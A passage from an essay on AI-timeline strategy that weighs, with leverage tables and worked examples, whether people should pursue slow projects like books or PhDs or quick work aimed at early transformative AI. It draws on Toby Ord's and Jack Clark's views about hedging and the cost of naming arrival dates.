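| 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | +3 |
| 1.5, 1, 0.67 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% | −5 |
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% | −13 |
| 3, 1, 0.33 (the post's figures) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | −26 |
| 2, 1, 0.2 | 36% | 30% | 24% | 10% | −14 |

The ranking of the periods is quite sensitive to how leverage changes over time. If leverage before 2029 is only one and a half times as high as in the years just after, and falls by the same proportion after 2036, the years after 2036 are still the most important period. The case for the degree is even more sensitive, because the degree stops being worthwhile once leverage before 2029 exceeds 1.2 times its level in the years just after. This is partly because the example gives the degree no lasting value. If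 the 40 percent advantage continued after 2036, the degree would also be worthwhile in the second row, though not with the post's own figures.

The last row is a rough attempt to combine the post with Forethought's estimates, for someone who works on preventing takeover. It assumes that survey respondents ignored how good the future would be. Dividing the threefold leverage before 2029 by 1.3 to 1.5 gives about 2, and a similar correction lowers the leverage after 2036 to about a fifth. More than half of the weight then falls between 2029 and 2036, close to the dates Taylor and MacAskill recommend to funders.

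These rows show where one more person's effort counts for most, given what everyone else is doing, not what share of the field should work on each period. The figures would change as people moved. tlevin isn't sure that the field's actual division is far from the 44, 24, 19 and 13 split. Ord's suspicion could still be right, because that split is itself heavily tilted towards early dates.

### Slow projects

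Ord's essay lists kinds of work that a focus on early AI arrival tends to displace, including founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, finishing a PhD, changing careers, rising through a government and training students. He thinks that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time once they account for AI's arrival.

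His own book is the simplest case, because a one-in-five chance of being too late leaves it with 80 percent of its value. A slow project has to be better still if quick work does more good when AI arrives soon. Suppose a quick project does one unit of good, or three if AI arrives within five years, and a slow project does nothing unless AI takes longer than that. The table shows how many times as good as the quick project the slow one has to be to make up for this.

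| Chance of AI within five years | Equal leverage | Threefold leverage if AI is early |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 13 times |

Ord told 80,000 Hours that it isn't unusual for a slow project to do ten times as much good as the quick alternatives. With that advantage, the slow project is the better choice everywhere except in the bottom right corner. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's November forecasts could well be in that corner, so the disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive still matters for people with exceptionally good slow options.

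Toby Ord's examples are encouraging, but they are selected successes. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to persuade people to give more to charity, has attracted more than 10,000 members. AI governance was barely a field ten years ago, and governments now compete for its experts. Most new organisations and fields don't do nearly so well. If one project in twenty does a hundred times as much good as the quick alternative and the rest do nothing, the average project does five times as much good as the alternative. That is above the threshold at even odds, but not by much.

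Ord thinks people also avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if, for example, transformative AI arrived while their finished book manuscript was waiting to be printed. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists choosing the plan that minimises regret among the mistakes Ord sees.

The formal rule of minimax regret avoids this mistake. Suppose the book does ten units of good if AI is late and the quick project does one. An author who writes the book loses one unit if AI is early, or three with the higher leverage. An author who doesn't write it loses nine if AI is late, so the rule favors writing the book. People who fear feeling foolish consider only the regret of wasting their time, not the regret of giving up a good project for nothing.

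Some slow work could also affect when transformative AI arrives. Ord thinks countries may eventually want a treaty to delay superintelligence, but will be more willing to sign one if somebody has a credible plan for building it safely later. Without such a plan, delay could look like giving up the benefits for good. A research programme like Bengio's might therefore be most useful when leaders are deciding whether to wait, even if it hasn't finished by then.

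Ord was particularly frustrated by advice that everyone should do only work that produces results within a year. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone go quite that far, and attributed such advice to exasperation at how little urgency governments show. Ord shares that exasperation, and thinks governments are making a much bigger mistake by neglecting the possibility that transformative AI arrives early than his colleagues are by being overconfident that it will.

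He thinks individuals should specialise while the field as a whole hedges. Some people would prepare for transformative AI arriving soon, and others would take on slower work that will be useful if it arrives late. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice if no one is doing the slower work. Individual researchers can't easily see that, so the job probably falls to funders and career advisers, who would first have to find out what people are working on.

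### The cost of naming a date

Preparing for early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried about this in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (March 2025). He thought powerful AI might arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027, but had so far recommended only measures that would be useful whenever it arrived, such as independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy, more chip factories and power stations, and stronger security at AI companies. He conceded that these would almost certainly not be enough if AI came that soon.

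Clark calls the stronger measures "regretful actions" because people would regret them if transformative AI took longer to arrive. Extreme security could make AI companies miserable places to work and slow their research, and the companies might later abandon it. Compulsory testing before release could provoke a backlash like the one against the California bill vetoed in 2024. Clark's company would bear some of the burden of both measures, which is a reason to treat his estimates with caution. Neither measure would be wasted if transformative AI came late. For example, testers who found a dangerous flaw in 2027 would have done some good whenever it arrived.

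Clark fears that people who publicly dramatise a particular danger to get politicians' attention will look alarmist if it doesn't appear, and that politicians will then ignore later warnings. A vivid demonstration of a danger could also give someone the idea of causing it.

Loud campaigns are an exception to Greenblatt's claim that work aimed at early AI does little harm if AI arrives late. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that AI arrives early, in which case a campaign would do one unit of good, multiplied by three for leverage. The expected benefit is 0.75 units. In the other 75 percent of cases the organisers lose some trust, so the campaign is worthwhile only if that loss does less than one unit of harm. The loss may matter a lot in those cases, because a treaty or a new law would depend on people still listening.

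Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many news outlets presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. He points out that forecasters mean a named year as a midpoint, while most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Giving a range or stating the odds helps. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028 can say in advance that there is a three-in-four chance it won't have arrived by then.
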